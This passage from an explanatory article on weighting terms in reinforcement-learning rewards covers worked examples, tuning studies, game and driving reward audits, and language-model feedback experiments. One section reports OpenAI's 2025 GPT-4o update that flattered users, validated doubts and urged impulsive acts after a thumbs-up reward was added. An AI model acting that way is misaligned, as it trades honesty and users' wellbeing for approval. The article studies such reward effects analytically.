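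The limit matters only if someone wants a policy in the dent. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives the example of a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a mixed site with smaller amounts of both. The owner prefers the mixed site because it partly satisfies two kinds of client. If the mixed site yields little enough, no pair of mineral prices makes it the most valuable choice, so the owner's preference can't be expressed as a weighted sum.

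### Alternating between policies

The courier's designer can avoid the dent by mixing the two extreme policies. If the robot uses the fast policy for a randomly chosen 62.5% of its hours and the careful one for the rest, it averages 8.125 deliveries and 2.5 collisions. The middle policy makes only 7 deliveries with the same number of collisions. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) credits the general result to Vamplew and colleagues. If random choices are acceptable, mixing policies that are each best for some choice of weights is enough to produce an optimal policy for any preference in which more of each objective is better.

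But ordinary training won't produce this mixture. At any weight other than 1.25, one of the two policies scores higher than every mixture, and at 1.25 all mixtures tie. The designer has to train both policies and then program the agent to alternate between them.

The mixture also matches the middle policy only on average. If the building's manager tolerates at most 3 collisions in any hour, the random mixture breaks this rule in 62.5% of hours, whereas a middle policy with a steady 2 or 3 collisions never does. The robot could instead drive fast for the first 37.5 minutes of each hour and carefully for the rest, which gives roughly 8 deliveries and 2.5 collisions every hour with no randomness. This policy is non-stationary, meaning that its actions depend on more than the current situation, in this case on the time. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* notes that the best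 policy may have to be non-stationary if preferences are non-linear and the policy cannot be random.

Some tasks can't be divided up like this. Suppose a language model gives half its users a long, thorough answer and the other half a single line. The average length may be what the designer wanted, but no user gets an answer of medium length.

### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

So far, the robot has always settled on the policy with the highest score. Many algorithms add something to the reward that stops the agent from settling completely. The bonus in soft actor-critic (SAC) for keeping choices partly random is an *entropy bonus*. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the options. If the robot picks the careful policy with probability p and the fast one otherwise, the total that training maximises is

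5·p + (10 − 4w)·(1 − p) + α·[−p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p)]

The expression in square brackets is the entropy and α is its weight. At the maximum, a small change in p makes no difference to the total, which gives

5 − (10 − 4w) = α·ln(p / (1 − p))

and therefore

odds of careful over fast = exp((4w − 5)/α)

The jump at 1.25 has become a slope, and α determines how steep it is:

| Collision weight | Odds at α = 1 | Chance of careful | Odds at α = 0.1 | Chance of careful |
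|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 27% | 0.000045 | 0.0045% |
| 1.25 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 73% | 22,026 | 99.995% |

With α = 1, the chance of the careful policy rises from 10% to 90% as w goes from 0.70 to 1.80. With α = 0.1, the same rise happens between w = 1.20 and w = 1.30, so a designer who tried weights of 1 and 1.5 would see what looks like a switch. With the bonus, the robot would choose the middle policy, which makes 7 deliveries, 14% of the time at w = 1.25 and α = 1, but at every weight either the fast or the careful policy is more likely.

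A KL penalty works in much the same way, except that it charges the agent for departing from a reference model instead of for being predictable. If α is now the weight of the penalty, the formula becomes

odds of careful over fast = reference odds × exp((4w − 5)/α)

If the reference model chooses both policies equally often, the result is the same as with an entropy bonus. If it chooses the careful policy only 1% of the time, the midpoint of the slope also moves. The trained robot then chooses the careful policy half the time at w = 2.40 when α = 1, and at w = 1.36 when α = 0.1. A designer who set w to 1.5 based on the exchange rate alone would get a robot that chooses the careful policy 99.6% of the time with the weaker penalty (α = 0.1) and 2.7% of the time with the stronger one (α = 1).

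Like the bonus, the KL penalty is a term in the weighted sum, so both lose influence when the designer scales up the other weights. In the example with two policies, the entropy is at most 0.69, so at α = 1 the bonus is worth up to 0.69 points, which is large compared with the 1 point separating the policies. Multiplying the delivery and collision weights by ten, to 10 and 15, puts the policies 10 points apart, and the robot behaves as if α had been cut to 0.1. It then chooses the careful policy with probability 99.995% instead of 73%, although the exchange rate is the same.

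This is why engineers have to tune the overall scale of the reward. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues, 2024) cites the 2018 paper that introduced soft actor-critic for the finding that the algorithm is particularly sensitive to this scale, because it affects how much the agent explores. GRPO is less sensitive to scale because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor common to all the rewards. A KL penalty that GRPO applies separately therefore keeps its relative strength when the rewards are rescaled.

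### Weights and the algorithm's other settings

The switching points above assume that the algorithm finds the best policy for any given weights. In practice, whether it does depends on its hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the policy) and the discount factor. Dierkes and colleagues mapped how hyperparameters and reward weights interact in Lunar Lander, using the algorithm Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO).

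The researchers varied one hyperparameter and one reward weight at a time. The hyperparameters were the learning rate, the discount factor and a setting for how the algorithm estimates advantages. The weights were on distance, velocity and tilting, each 100 by default. For every pair, the researchers tried 100 values of the hyperparameter with 100 values of the weight, making 10,000 combinations, and averaged ten training runs for each combination. They measured success by how quickly the craft landed, not by the reward.

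The range of weights that led to successful training depended on the hyperparameter and sometimes ended abruptly. Some ranges of weights gave poor results at every value of the hyperparameter. The best distance weight varied a great deal with the hyperparameters, while the best velocity weight varied less. For the distance weight, the region of good settings was non-convex, so a setting halfway between two good ones could be bad.

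The best tilting weight was mostly close to zero, which suggests that the agent didn't need the term. This fits what MacGlashan and colleagues suspected, that their Lunar Lander agent relied too heavily on such terms. The abrupt edges in the maps look like switching points, but they could also be where the agent stops learning. The maps show landing times, which can't distinguish the two explanations.

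Dierkes and colleagues then let a search program choose the settings in four simulated tasks. It tuned the reward weights, the hyperparameters, or both. The researchers ran each search five times, retrained the winning settings ten times and reported medians:

| Task and algorithm | Defaults | Weights tuned | Hyperparameters tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, SAC (distance walked) | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
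| Humanoid, PPO (distance walked) | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Ant, PPO (distance walked) | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Wipe, SAC (dirt wiped, maximum 142) | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |
| Lunar Lander, SAC (landing time, lower is better) | 208 | 175 | 194 | 177 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO (landing time, lower is better) | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |

For the humanoid robot with soft actor-critic, tuning the reward weights and overall reward scale helped more than tuning the hyperparameters. With PPO, the same robot benefited more from tuning the hyperparameters. So weights that look bad may only be bad for one algorithm. The researchers recommend tuning weights and hyperparameters together, which was usually no slower than tuning either alone. In most of the soft actor-critic experiments, the joint search matched the best of the narrower searches after about a third of its budget.

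That budget still equalled 80 full training runs with soft actor-critic and 133 with PPO, which would be a lot for a large model. The gains from better weights were also uneven. In the Wipe task, where a robot arm cleans a table, tuning the weights as well as the hyperparameters gained only 4 points over tuning the hyperparameters alone, even though the seven default weights range from −10 to 50 and would be expected to need careful tuning. Picking the weights at random gained 2 points.

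The search covered values for each weight from zero to the next power of ten above the task designers' default, so a default of 5 gave a range from 0 to 10. Dierkes and colleagues justify this by saying that practitioners usually know roughly how important each term is but struggle to find the exact ratios. If a designer had the units wrong by a factor of 200, as in the force sensor example, the right weight could easily be outside the range, or so close to zero that the search would miss it.

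### Tuning by trial and error

Most designers choose weights by trial and error instead of using a search program. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function this way. The researchers wanted to know whether such weights still work when the algorithm changes.

The experiment used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it becomes thirsty with a probability of 10%. Its real goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. The reward function is a weighted sum of four terms, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Each term is 1 in its own situation and 0 in the others. The experiment used nine possible values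 for each weight. Removing combinations that obviously rewarded the wrong thing left 5,196 reward functions.

Booth and colleagues trained ten agents on each reward function and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the real goal. Then they changed one hyperparameter and ranked them again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05, tau was 0.11. Ignoring ties, the two rankings put a pair of reward functions in the same order only about 56% of the time. Between different discount factors, tau ranged from 0.04 to 0.12.

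A second test compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions. Only PPO and a related algorithm, A2C, produced noticeably similar rankings, with a tau of 0.25. For both, the best reward function gave 1 point for each step without hunger, which is the real goal with no additional guidance.

Some of this disagreement may be noise. If thousands of reward functions perform about equally well, testing each with ten agents isn't enough to rank them reliably, and the rankings would differ even if the hyperparameters had no effect. The individual cases are stronger evidence, because the researchers repeated the most extreme ones 1,000 times. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained with it spent about 94,000 of their 400,000 training steps not hungry when the discount factor was 0.8, but only about 12,600 when it was 0.99.

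Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people an hour each to train the best agent they could in the same world. The group included 17 doctoral students and 7 advanced undergraduates, so calling them experts is slightly generous, but all had used reinforcement learning in research or passed an in-depth course that covered it. Each participant tried 4.1 reward functions on average.

53% of participants submitted a reward function whose best policy wasn't the right one in every layout. One participant gave −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though they seem to rank the four situations sensibly. Drinking earns 0.3 on most steps, while an agent that goes for food becomes thirsty and gets negative rewards on the walk back.

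Most participants (83%) described deciding how good each situation was and giving it a matching number. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time.

Another participant's reward function worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite corners. The four reward values were the same in both layouts, but the longer walk to fetch food was enough to change which policy was best. A set of weights that works in testing can therefore fail later because the surroundings have changed.

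The study also examined the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layout. It reports that 68% of them had overfitted their reward function, meaning that they had tuned it too closely to one set-up. The study defines overfitting rather broadly, counting anyone who had earlier tried a reward function that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms, even if they had never used that algorithm.

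Scale may explain much of the most striking case. One participant tried rewards of −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1, which scored 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm, then submitted −5, 15, 5 and 100, which scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. The ratios between the rewards also changed, but the main difference is that the largest reward became a hundred times larger.

### Language models as reward designers

Language models can now do some of this work. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), Ma, Subramanian and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to write reward functions for a racing game. They compared the results with GT Sophy, an agent that Sony had trained to a superhuman level with eight reward terms designed by experts.

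The researchers gave the language model the instruction "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The model divided this into reward terms, wrote the code for each and suggested the weights. In each round it wrote ten reward functions, and the researchers trained agents on five of them. A second model, GPT-4.1, compared the agents in pairs using videos and driving data. One researcher then described what was wrong with the winner, and GPT-4o revised the terms and weights. After four rounds, the researchers trained a final agent for as long as GT Sophy had been trained.

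They ran the whole process ten times and tested the final agents in four-lap races against 19 cars, starting from last place. An agent failed if it spent more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| | Full system | One reward function per round | No human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Finished higher than GT Sophy on average | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

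Without human feedback, the agents could be very fast but often hit other cars or left the track, even though the reward functions all had terms meant to prevent this. Ma and colleagues found that all 200 reward functions they examined from the full system had terms for collisions, staying on the track and forward progress.

The reward functions differed mainly in their weights. The researchers took the one behind an agent that had beaten GT Sophy and adjusted the weights of the other reward functions to match it as closely as possible. The average correlation rose to nearly 1, even though many of these reward functions had produced poor agents. GPT-4o had evidently found suitable terms almost every time but was less reliable at weighting them. Ma and colleagues took no special care over the weights and describe tuning them as an open problem.

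The difficulty may come partly from the information given to GPT-4o. For each term, it received the weighted total over an evaluation race, taken every 100 training epochs. These totals show how large a term is and how it changes during training, but not how much it differs between actions.

To test whether better weights would have been enough, the researchers trained new agents with the reward functions from two of the weaker runs, using the adjusted weights. They also multiplied all the weights by a constant so that the rewards were about the same size as the successful ones. The size of the rewards matters because the training algorithm, a version of soft actor-critic, had a fixed entropy weight of 0.01.

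In one of the two runs, the new weights improved the agent. In the other, the agent finished in better positions but had more collisions than expected from the successful reward function, although the two reward functions were almost perfectly correlated. The researchers had measured that correlation on laps driven by other agents, which may not have included the situations the new agent encountered. The small remaining difference between the functions may also have been enough to make the agent more aggressive, as happens to the courier robot when its collision weight falls from 1.26 to 1.24.

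## Reward weights and style in games, robots and language models

The Gran Turismo agents all had the same races to win, and the weights largely determined how roughly they drove. There are similar cases in other games, robots and language models, where the task stays the same and a change in the reward changes the agent's style. Few of these cases isolate the effect of a single weight.

### Three fighting styles

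In *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Oh, Rho and colleagues trained agents for Blade & Soul, a commercial online game in which two characters duel for up to three minutes. An agent gets 10 points for a win and −10 for a defeat. It also gains points when its opponent loses health and loses points when its own health falls, on a scale where full health is 10.

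To produce different styles, the researchers added penalties for each time step and for distance from the opponent. They also changed how much the agent's health counted relative to its opponent's.

| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time penalty | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Distance penalty | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Own health : opponent's health | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
| Average game length (seconds) | 66.6 | 91.7 | 179.9 |
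| Wins against a baseline agent | 59.5% | 63.8% | 63.2% |
| Wins and losses against professionals | 11–1 | 5–7 | 5–5 |

The aggressive agent's games lasted little more than a minute, while the defensive agent's ran almost exactly to the 180-second limit.

The time penalty looks tiny next to 10 points for a win, but the agent pays it ten times a second. If the penalty is c per step, the discount factor is γ and the game ends after T steps, the discounted total is

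−c·(1 + γ + ... + γ^(T−1)) = −c/(1 − γ) + γ^T·c/(1 − γ)

The first part is the same for every policy, and the second is what the agent would get from a bonus of c/(1 − γ) for ending the game. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.995, the time penalty is therefore equivalent to a bonus for finishing, whether the agent wins or loses, of 1.6 points for the aggressive agent and 0.8 points for the balanced one. Since a win and a defeat are 20 points apart, the time penalty alone probably doesn't explain the large differences in game length.

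The health ratio may explain more of the defensive agent's behaviour. At 5:5, an exchange of blows in which both fighters lose the same amount of health doesn't change the reward. At 6:4, the same exchange lowers the reward, and to break even the agent must deal 1.5 points of damage for every point it takes. Against opponents of similar strength it will often fail to do that, so it may do better by staying out of reach.

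The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers never changed one quantity alone. The aggressive agent has twice the balanced agent's time penalty and ten times its distance penalty, and the defensive agent differs from the balanced one in all three quantities. The researchers also ran only one training process for each style, which took two weeks.

The best style depended on the opponent. Against a baseline agent trained only on winning and health, the aggressive agent did slightly worse than the other two. Against professional players it did far better, even though the researchers delayed its actions by an average of 230 milliseconds to match human reactions. The professionals explained in an interview that human players often need a break between fights, which the aggressive agent never allowed. The samples were small, however, and in the first round of games the professionals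 chose how often to play each agent.

An agent's style also affected how much it gained from training against varied opponents. Oh and colleagues trained some agents against all three styles and others only against past versions of their own style, then tested both groups on unfamiliar opponents. The defensive agent's win rate was 75.3% with the varied training and 56.5% without it, while the aggressive agent's was almost the same either way (64.8% and 64.7%). The researchers attribute this to the aggressive agent forcing every opponent to fight back, which makes its fights similar whoever it faces.

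### Styles learned from recordings

Distance from an opponent is easy to put into a formula, but recklessness isn't. Ahlberg, Sestini and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Personas for Games with Multimodal Adversarial Imitation Learning*, derive the style terms from recordings of human players instead. Their method, MultiGAIL, trains a separate network called a discriminator for each style. Its target output is 1 for the recorded actions and −1 for the agent's actions. The style reward is

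r_style = Σ α_i·max[0, 1 − 0.25·(D_i − 1)²]

where D_i is the discriminator's output for style i and α_i is the weight of that style. Each style's score is 1 if the agent's action looks exactly like the recordings and 0 if it looks nothing like them. The total reward is the task reward plus the style reward, both with a weight of 1. The style weights change from one training episode to the next, and the agent receives them as inputs, so a user can adjust a trained agent's style without retraining it.

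The researchers tested the method in a racing game, with careful and reckless styles, and in a game where the agent crosses a city by jumping, zigzagging or sidestepping. In the city game, the weights pushed behaviour in the intended direction. Each style's weight had a correlation of between 0.62 and 0.65 with that style's characteristic action, and negative correlations with the other two styles' actions.

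The weights didn't control the exact proportions well, though. Each style's score runs from 0 to 1, yet giving all three styles a weight of 0.3 didn't produce an even blend. The agent's measured use of jumping was 0.40 when jumping and zigzagging had full weight, but only 0.05 when sidestepping also had full weight. The agent can take only one action at a time in this game, so more of one style leaves less room for the others.

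With both style weights set to zero, the racing agent drove like an average of the careful and reckless styles. The researchers had expected it to drive randomly. A single network handles every combination of weights, so it may have carried over behavior from the combinations that rewarded a style.

Ahlberg and colleagues ran each combination for 30 episodes and could change one style weight at a time. But they changed the weights of an agent already trained on many combinations, which isn't the same as training a new agent for each. They also kept the balance between task and style fixed.

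### Measuring playstyle

Lin's doctoral thesis, *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes four ways to measure how an agent plays. The simplest uses hand-picked features, such as game length or the ratio of kills to deaths. These features are easy to interpret, but they miss subtle differences, and an expert has to choose them for each game.

A second approach is to train a model on records of play. A classifier needs examples labelled by style, while clustering works without labels but may find groups that are unrelated to style.

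The other two approaches compare decisions more directly. If researchers have access to the policies or to detailed records, they can compare the probabilities that two policies assign to each action in the same situations. They can also sort the agents' observations into a limited number of states and compare what the agents do in the states that both visited.

Comparing agents in similar situations matters because a difference in circumstances can look like a difference in style. If an aggressive fighter and a defensive one made identical choices at any given distance from an opponent, the aggressive one would still use more close-range attacks overall because it spends more time at close range. Game length is a weak measure of style for a similar reason, since it also depends on the opponent.

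The ranking of methods can also depend on the measure used. Ahlberg and colleagues compared MultiGAIL with an older method that trains a separate agent for each style, and measured how far each agent's actions were from the human recordings. For careful driving, MultiGAIL was much closer by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence (3.75 against 19.44) but slightly further away by Wasserstein distance (0.28 against 0.26).

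The KL divergence of a distribution Q from a distribution P is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P·ln(P/Q)

and it becomes very large if Q gives almost no probability to something that is common under P. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so a near miss costs little. An agent that steers slightly differently from a human could therefore look very different on the first measure and almost the same on the second.

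### Energy and gait

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained a four-legged robot to move at a set speed without wasting energy. The reward at each step is

r = −20·|v − v_target| − v_side² − v_turn² − 0.04·P + 20·v_target

Here v is the forward speed, v_side and v_turn measure sideways movement and turning, and P is the mechanical power of the robot's twelve motors. The last term is a bonus for staying upright.

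The researchers trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds and kept the energy weight at 0.04. Although no term in the reward specified a gait, the robot learned to walk at 0.375 metres per second, to trot at 0.9 and to bounce at 1.5, with all four feet off the ground for about half of each bouncing cycle.

The energy penalty is small compared with the rest of the reward. If the robot moves straight ahead at or below the target speed, the formula simplifies to

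r = 20·v − 0.04·P

When bouncing, the simulated robot moved at 1.439 metres per second and used 90.7 units of energy per metre. If these units are joules, the robot earned about 28.8 points a step for speed and lost about 5.2 for energy. When walking, it earned about 7.1 and lost 0.4. The energy term is smaller but can still determine the gait, because all gaits that reach the target speed get the same points for speed and differ mainly in how much energy they use.

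Based on the same figures, a higher energy weight could make the robot trot instead of bounce. In simulation, the trot covered 0.97 metres a second and used 41.2 units of energy per metre. If the target is 1.5 metres per second and the energy weight is w, bouncing scores 28.8 − 130.5w and trotting scores 19.4 − 40.0w. The scores are equal when w is about 0.10. Above that, the robot should trot and miss its target speed, if these are the only two options.

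Fu and colleagues didn't test this, or any other value of the energy weight except zero. Without the energy term, all the policies made the simulated robots tap their feet at high frequency, which wastes energy and could burn out a real robot's motors. One of the simulated robots also fell off the terrain after four seconds.

The energy term wasn't enough to produce good gaits, either. On flat ground without small bumps, all ten training runs with the same reward produced unnatural, unstable gaits. When the researchers trained a single policy for the whole range of speeds, it learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted even at high speeds, where trotting is inefficient. To get all three gaits from one policy, they first had to train it to imitate the three separate policies.

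Other designers often add separate penalties for torque, changes in torque, foot slip, joint speed and large actions. All five quantities fell during training even though the reward didn't include them, because they were strongly correlated with energy use. A designer who penalised all five as well as energy use could be penalising much the same behaviour six times.

### What published driving rewards prefer

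A reward function can also favour a style that its designers would reject. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined reward functions from 19 papers on self-driving cars, ten of them in detail. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward for a car that crashes halfway to its destination, one that stays parked and one that arrives safely. They assumed that almost anyone would prefer a parked car to a crash, but seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher total reward than staying parked.

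| Task | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving (CARLA) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving (CIRL) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (LeTS-Drive) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(For the LeTS-Drive crash, the paper prints −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The figure in the table follows from the paper's own formula and also reproduces its later results.)

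In the roundabout task, the car loses 10 points for a collision and 0.1 points at every step as a time penalty, and it earns points at every step for its speed. At 5 metres per second, it earns 4.9 points every tenth of a second after the time penalty, so it makes up for the collision penalty in about 0.2 seconds of driving.

The driving simulator CARLA came with a reward function that gives 1 point per metre of progress and weights collision damage by −0.00002. Knox and colleagues report that damage runs from 0 to 1, so a complete wreck cancels only 0.02 millimetres of progress. Someone may have chosen the weight for a damage scale with much larger values. With the reported range, the weight would have to be about 25 million times larger before staying parked scored higher than crashing halfway along the route.

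The two reward functions that do favour staying parked are still very tolerant of crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues find the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score. For the intersection task,

0.8·p − 10.1·(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 0.835. A car that crashes on one trip in six would do as well as one that never moves. The trips are only about 20 metres long, so this is one crash every 110 metres. LeTS-Drive is the strictest of the nine, but it accepts a crash about every kilometre. By the researchers' estimate, this is about 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

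The audit examined reward functions without training any agents, so it doesn't show that cars trained on them would crash. All nine functions score a safe arrival above a crash, so an agent that can arrive safely has good reason to do so. The seven that favour a crash over not driving are dangerous when driving carries a risk the agent can't remove, as in a storm, and not driving may be the best choice. One of the seven is for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The calculations ignore discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training.

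A realistic collision penalty could teach an untrained car to stand still, as the falling penalty did in Bipedal Walker. Knox and colleagues suggest the fix that worked there, which is to start with a low penalty weight and raise it during training.

They also found that at least 13 of the 19 reward functions included terms for how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane, as well as what the drive should achieve. These terms can produce an unwanted style. The designers of the racing agent acknowledged that their cars didn't take the best line through the track, partly because the reward encouraged them to stay in the middle.

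The designers of eight reward functions explained how they chose them, and in every case they adjusted the terms or weights by trial and error until the agent drove satisfactorily. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that driving researchers still pay too little attention to reward design. It adds that good driving depends on the region, weather and road type, which makes it harder for one fixed set of weights to suit every trip.

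### Longer and shorter answers

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, come closest to a clean test of a single weight. They trained T5-large, a small language model by today's standards, to answer questions using passages of text. Its reward had three main terms, each produced by a model trained on human judgements:

- Relevance gives +1 or −1 for each clause, depending on whether the clause seems relevant, coherent and not repetitive.
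- Factuality gives +1 or −1 for each sentence, depending on whether the passages support it.
- Completeness gives one score for the whole answer.

The researchers kept the factuality weight at 0.5 and the completeness weight at 0.3 and trained models with three different relevance weights. The results are averages over three training runs:

| Relevance weight | Average length | Clauses judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score |
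|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 74.9 | 64% | 76% | −0.231 |
| 0.3 | 98.7 | 51% | 82% | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 109.6 | 43% | 86% | 0.241 |

Halving the relevance weight made answers 46% longer. They were also more complete and more factual, but less relevant. Wu and colleagues think a high relevance weight encourages the model to answer directly instead of quoting background from the passages. Direct answers are shorter, and the model makes more factual errors when it doesn't rely on the passages.

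Suppose the model could add a factual background sentence with two clauses, both of which the relevance model labels irrelevant. The sentence would earn 0.5 points for factuality and lose twice the relevance weight. Adding it would lower the total reward by 0.3 at a relevance weight of 0.4, but raise it by 0.1 at a weight of 0.2. Before counting completeness, adding the sentence raises the total reward whenever the relevance weight is below 0.25.

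The relevance model is also least reliable on this kind of sentence. Its judgements of individual clauses were right about 70% of the time, and all 20 of the mistakes the researchers examined concerned background information that was related to the question but didn't answer it directly. So the relevance weight partly controls how strongly the language model learns from these mistakes.

Wu and colleagues also removed each term in turn and tested the models on a different set of questions:

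| Terms used | Average length | Clauses judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 101.8 | 52% | 83% | 0.266 |
| No relevance | 179.3 | 25% | 77% | 0.742 |
| No factuality | 78.1 | 72% | 64% | −0.177 |
| No completeness | 93.9 | 57% | 80% | 0.123 |

Without the relevance term, the model copied large amounts of text from the passages and its factuality score fell, even though cutting the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 had raised the score. A designer who tried only the three weights in the first experiment might have expected factuality to keep improving as the relevance weight fell to zero.

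The balance also shifted during training, even though the weights stayed constant. The relevance score rose quickly for the first 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell at first and later recovered. With the same reward function, stopping at step 250 would have produced a model with a noticeably different style.

The researchers read the three models' answers to 30 questions and found the expected difference in style for 24 of them. They didn't report how much the scores varied between the three training runs, so it's hard to say how precise the averages are.

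### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

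*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation for the model's sycophancy, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The GPT-4o update used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. OpenAI concluded that this new signal had weakened the influence of its other reward models, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI news article. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, found it interesting that the company had never before added a reward based on this data. He considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

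Adding a new reward term can reduce the influence of the existing terms even if their weights stay the same. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 points lower than an honest one on the existing terms, but 0.8 points higher on a new term for predicted thumbs-up ratings. Training favours the honest answer without the new term, but favours the flattering one if the new term has a weight above 0.625.

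OpenAI's offline evaluations before the release missed the problem. Its testers were told to consider tone and style but weren't explicitly told to check for sycophancy, though some felt that the model was slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. But those tests had much the same weakness as the new reward, since both depended on users' short-term reactions.

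The explanation is plausible, and OpenAI was in the best position to investigate. But it was made after the fact, and outsiders can't verify it without retraining the model with and without the new term. It also doesn't show how large a weight would have been safe.

None of these cases provides a detailed curve of behaviour against a single weight. Wu and colleagues come closest, testing three values with three training runs each. That is enough to make the direction of the effect believable, but not to locate a switching point or tell a sudden change from a gradual one.

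## Rescaling by known ranges and running statistics

Designers can remove differences in scale between reward terms before applying the weights, so that these differences don't decide what the agent learns. They can divide each term by a number known in advance, or have the training program keep statistics and adjust the divisors during training. Many programs also rescale the total reward, which can steady learning but doesn't change the balance between the terms.

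### Dividing by a known range

Suppose the courier robot can make at most 20 deliveries an hour, and its designer estimates that the worst driving would cause 40 collisions an hour. Dividing deliveries by 20 and collisions by 40 puts both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the choice of unit no longer affects the result. If the builders replace the collision counter with the force sensor, the worst case becomes 8,000 newtons an hour, and the fast policy's collisions come to 800/8,000 = 0.1, the same as 4/40.

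But the division also determines how collisions trade off against deliveries. With equal weights, a collision now subtracts 1/40 of a point and a delivery adds 1/20, so one extra delivery offsets two collisions. A designer who wants one collision to cancel out two deliveries has to give the rescaled collision term a weight of 4.

| Each term divided by | Deliveries that offset one collision | Fast policy | Careful policy |
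|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no rescaling) | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| its theoretical range (20 and 40) | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| the range between the two policies (5 and 4) | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the two terms have equal ranges, but the delivery term has more influence. The policies differ by 0.25 points on deliveries and by only 0.1 on collisions, because neither comes near 40 collisions an hour. A theoretical range includes outcomes that the agent may never produce, and rescaling by that range shrinks the differences between the outcomes it does produce.

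The third row divides each term by the difference between the two policies on that term, and the policies tie. This always happens when there are two terms and each policy is better on one of them, because each advantage becomes exactly one unit. The weights then break the tie, so they have the same meaning as swing weights in decision analysis. However, the designer needs to know both policies before training to calculate the divisors.

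### Maximum scores and experts' returns

Language-model rewards often have a known maximum, which makes the method easy to apply. In *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026) train a model to find things in pictures, such as the handle of a mug. The model locates the mug, then the handle, then checks its answer and may revise it. Its reward has terms for correct format, the position of each box it draws and several other things. Each term ranges from 0 to 1, or from −1 to 0 if it is a penalty.

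Every term has a weight of 1 except the overlap between the model's box and the correct one, which has a weight of 2. The researchers then divide the total by the highest possible score, which is 12 points for whole objects and 14 for parts, which have two extra terms. Overlap counts in both the first and the final answer, so it accounts for 4 points in either case.

The last division probably has little effect on training, because all answers to the same prompt have the same divisor and GRPO cancels any common factor, though not the weights and scales of the separate terms.

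A scale from 0 to 1 doesn't guarantee any spread, either. One of the terms gives a box

max(0, 1 − error/tolerance)

where the error is the average distance in pixels between the box's coordinates and the correct ones. Suppose four answers have errors of 7, 9, 12 and 20 pixels. With a tolerance of 6 pixels, they all score 0. With a tolerance of 600, they score between 0.97 and 0.99. With a tolerance of 24, they score between 0.17 and 0.71, so the term can tell them apart.

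Mehrab and colleagues note that if the tolerance is too loose, a box that is only near the target gets nearly full marks. If it is too strict, few answers score anything and the variance that GRPO needs disappears. They set the tolerance at 10% of the correct box's diagonal, with a minimum of 3 pixels and a maximum of 10.

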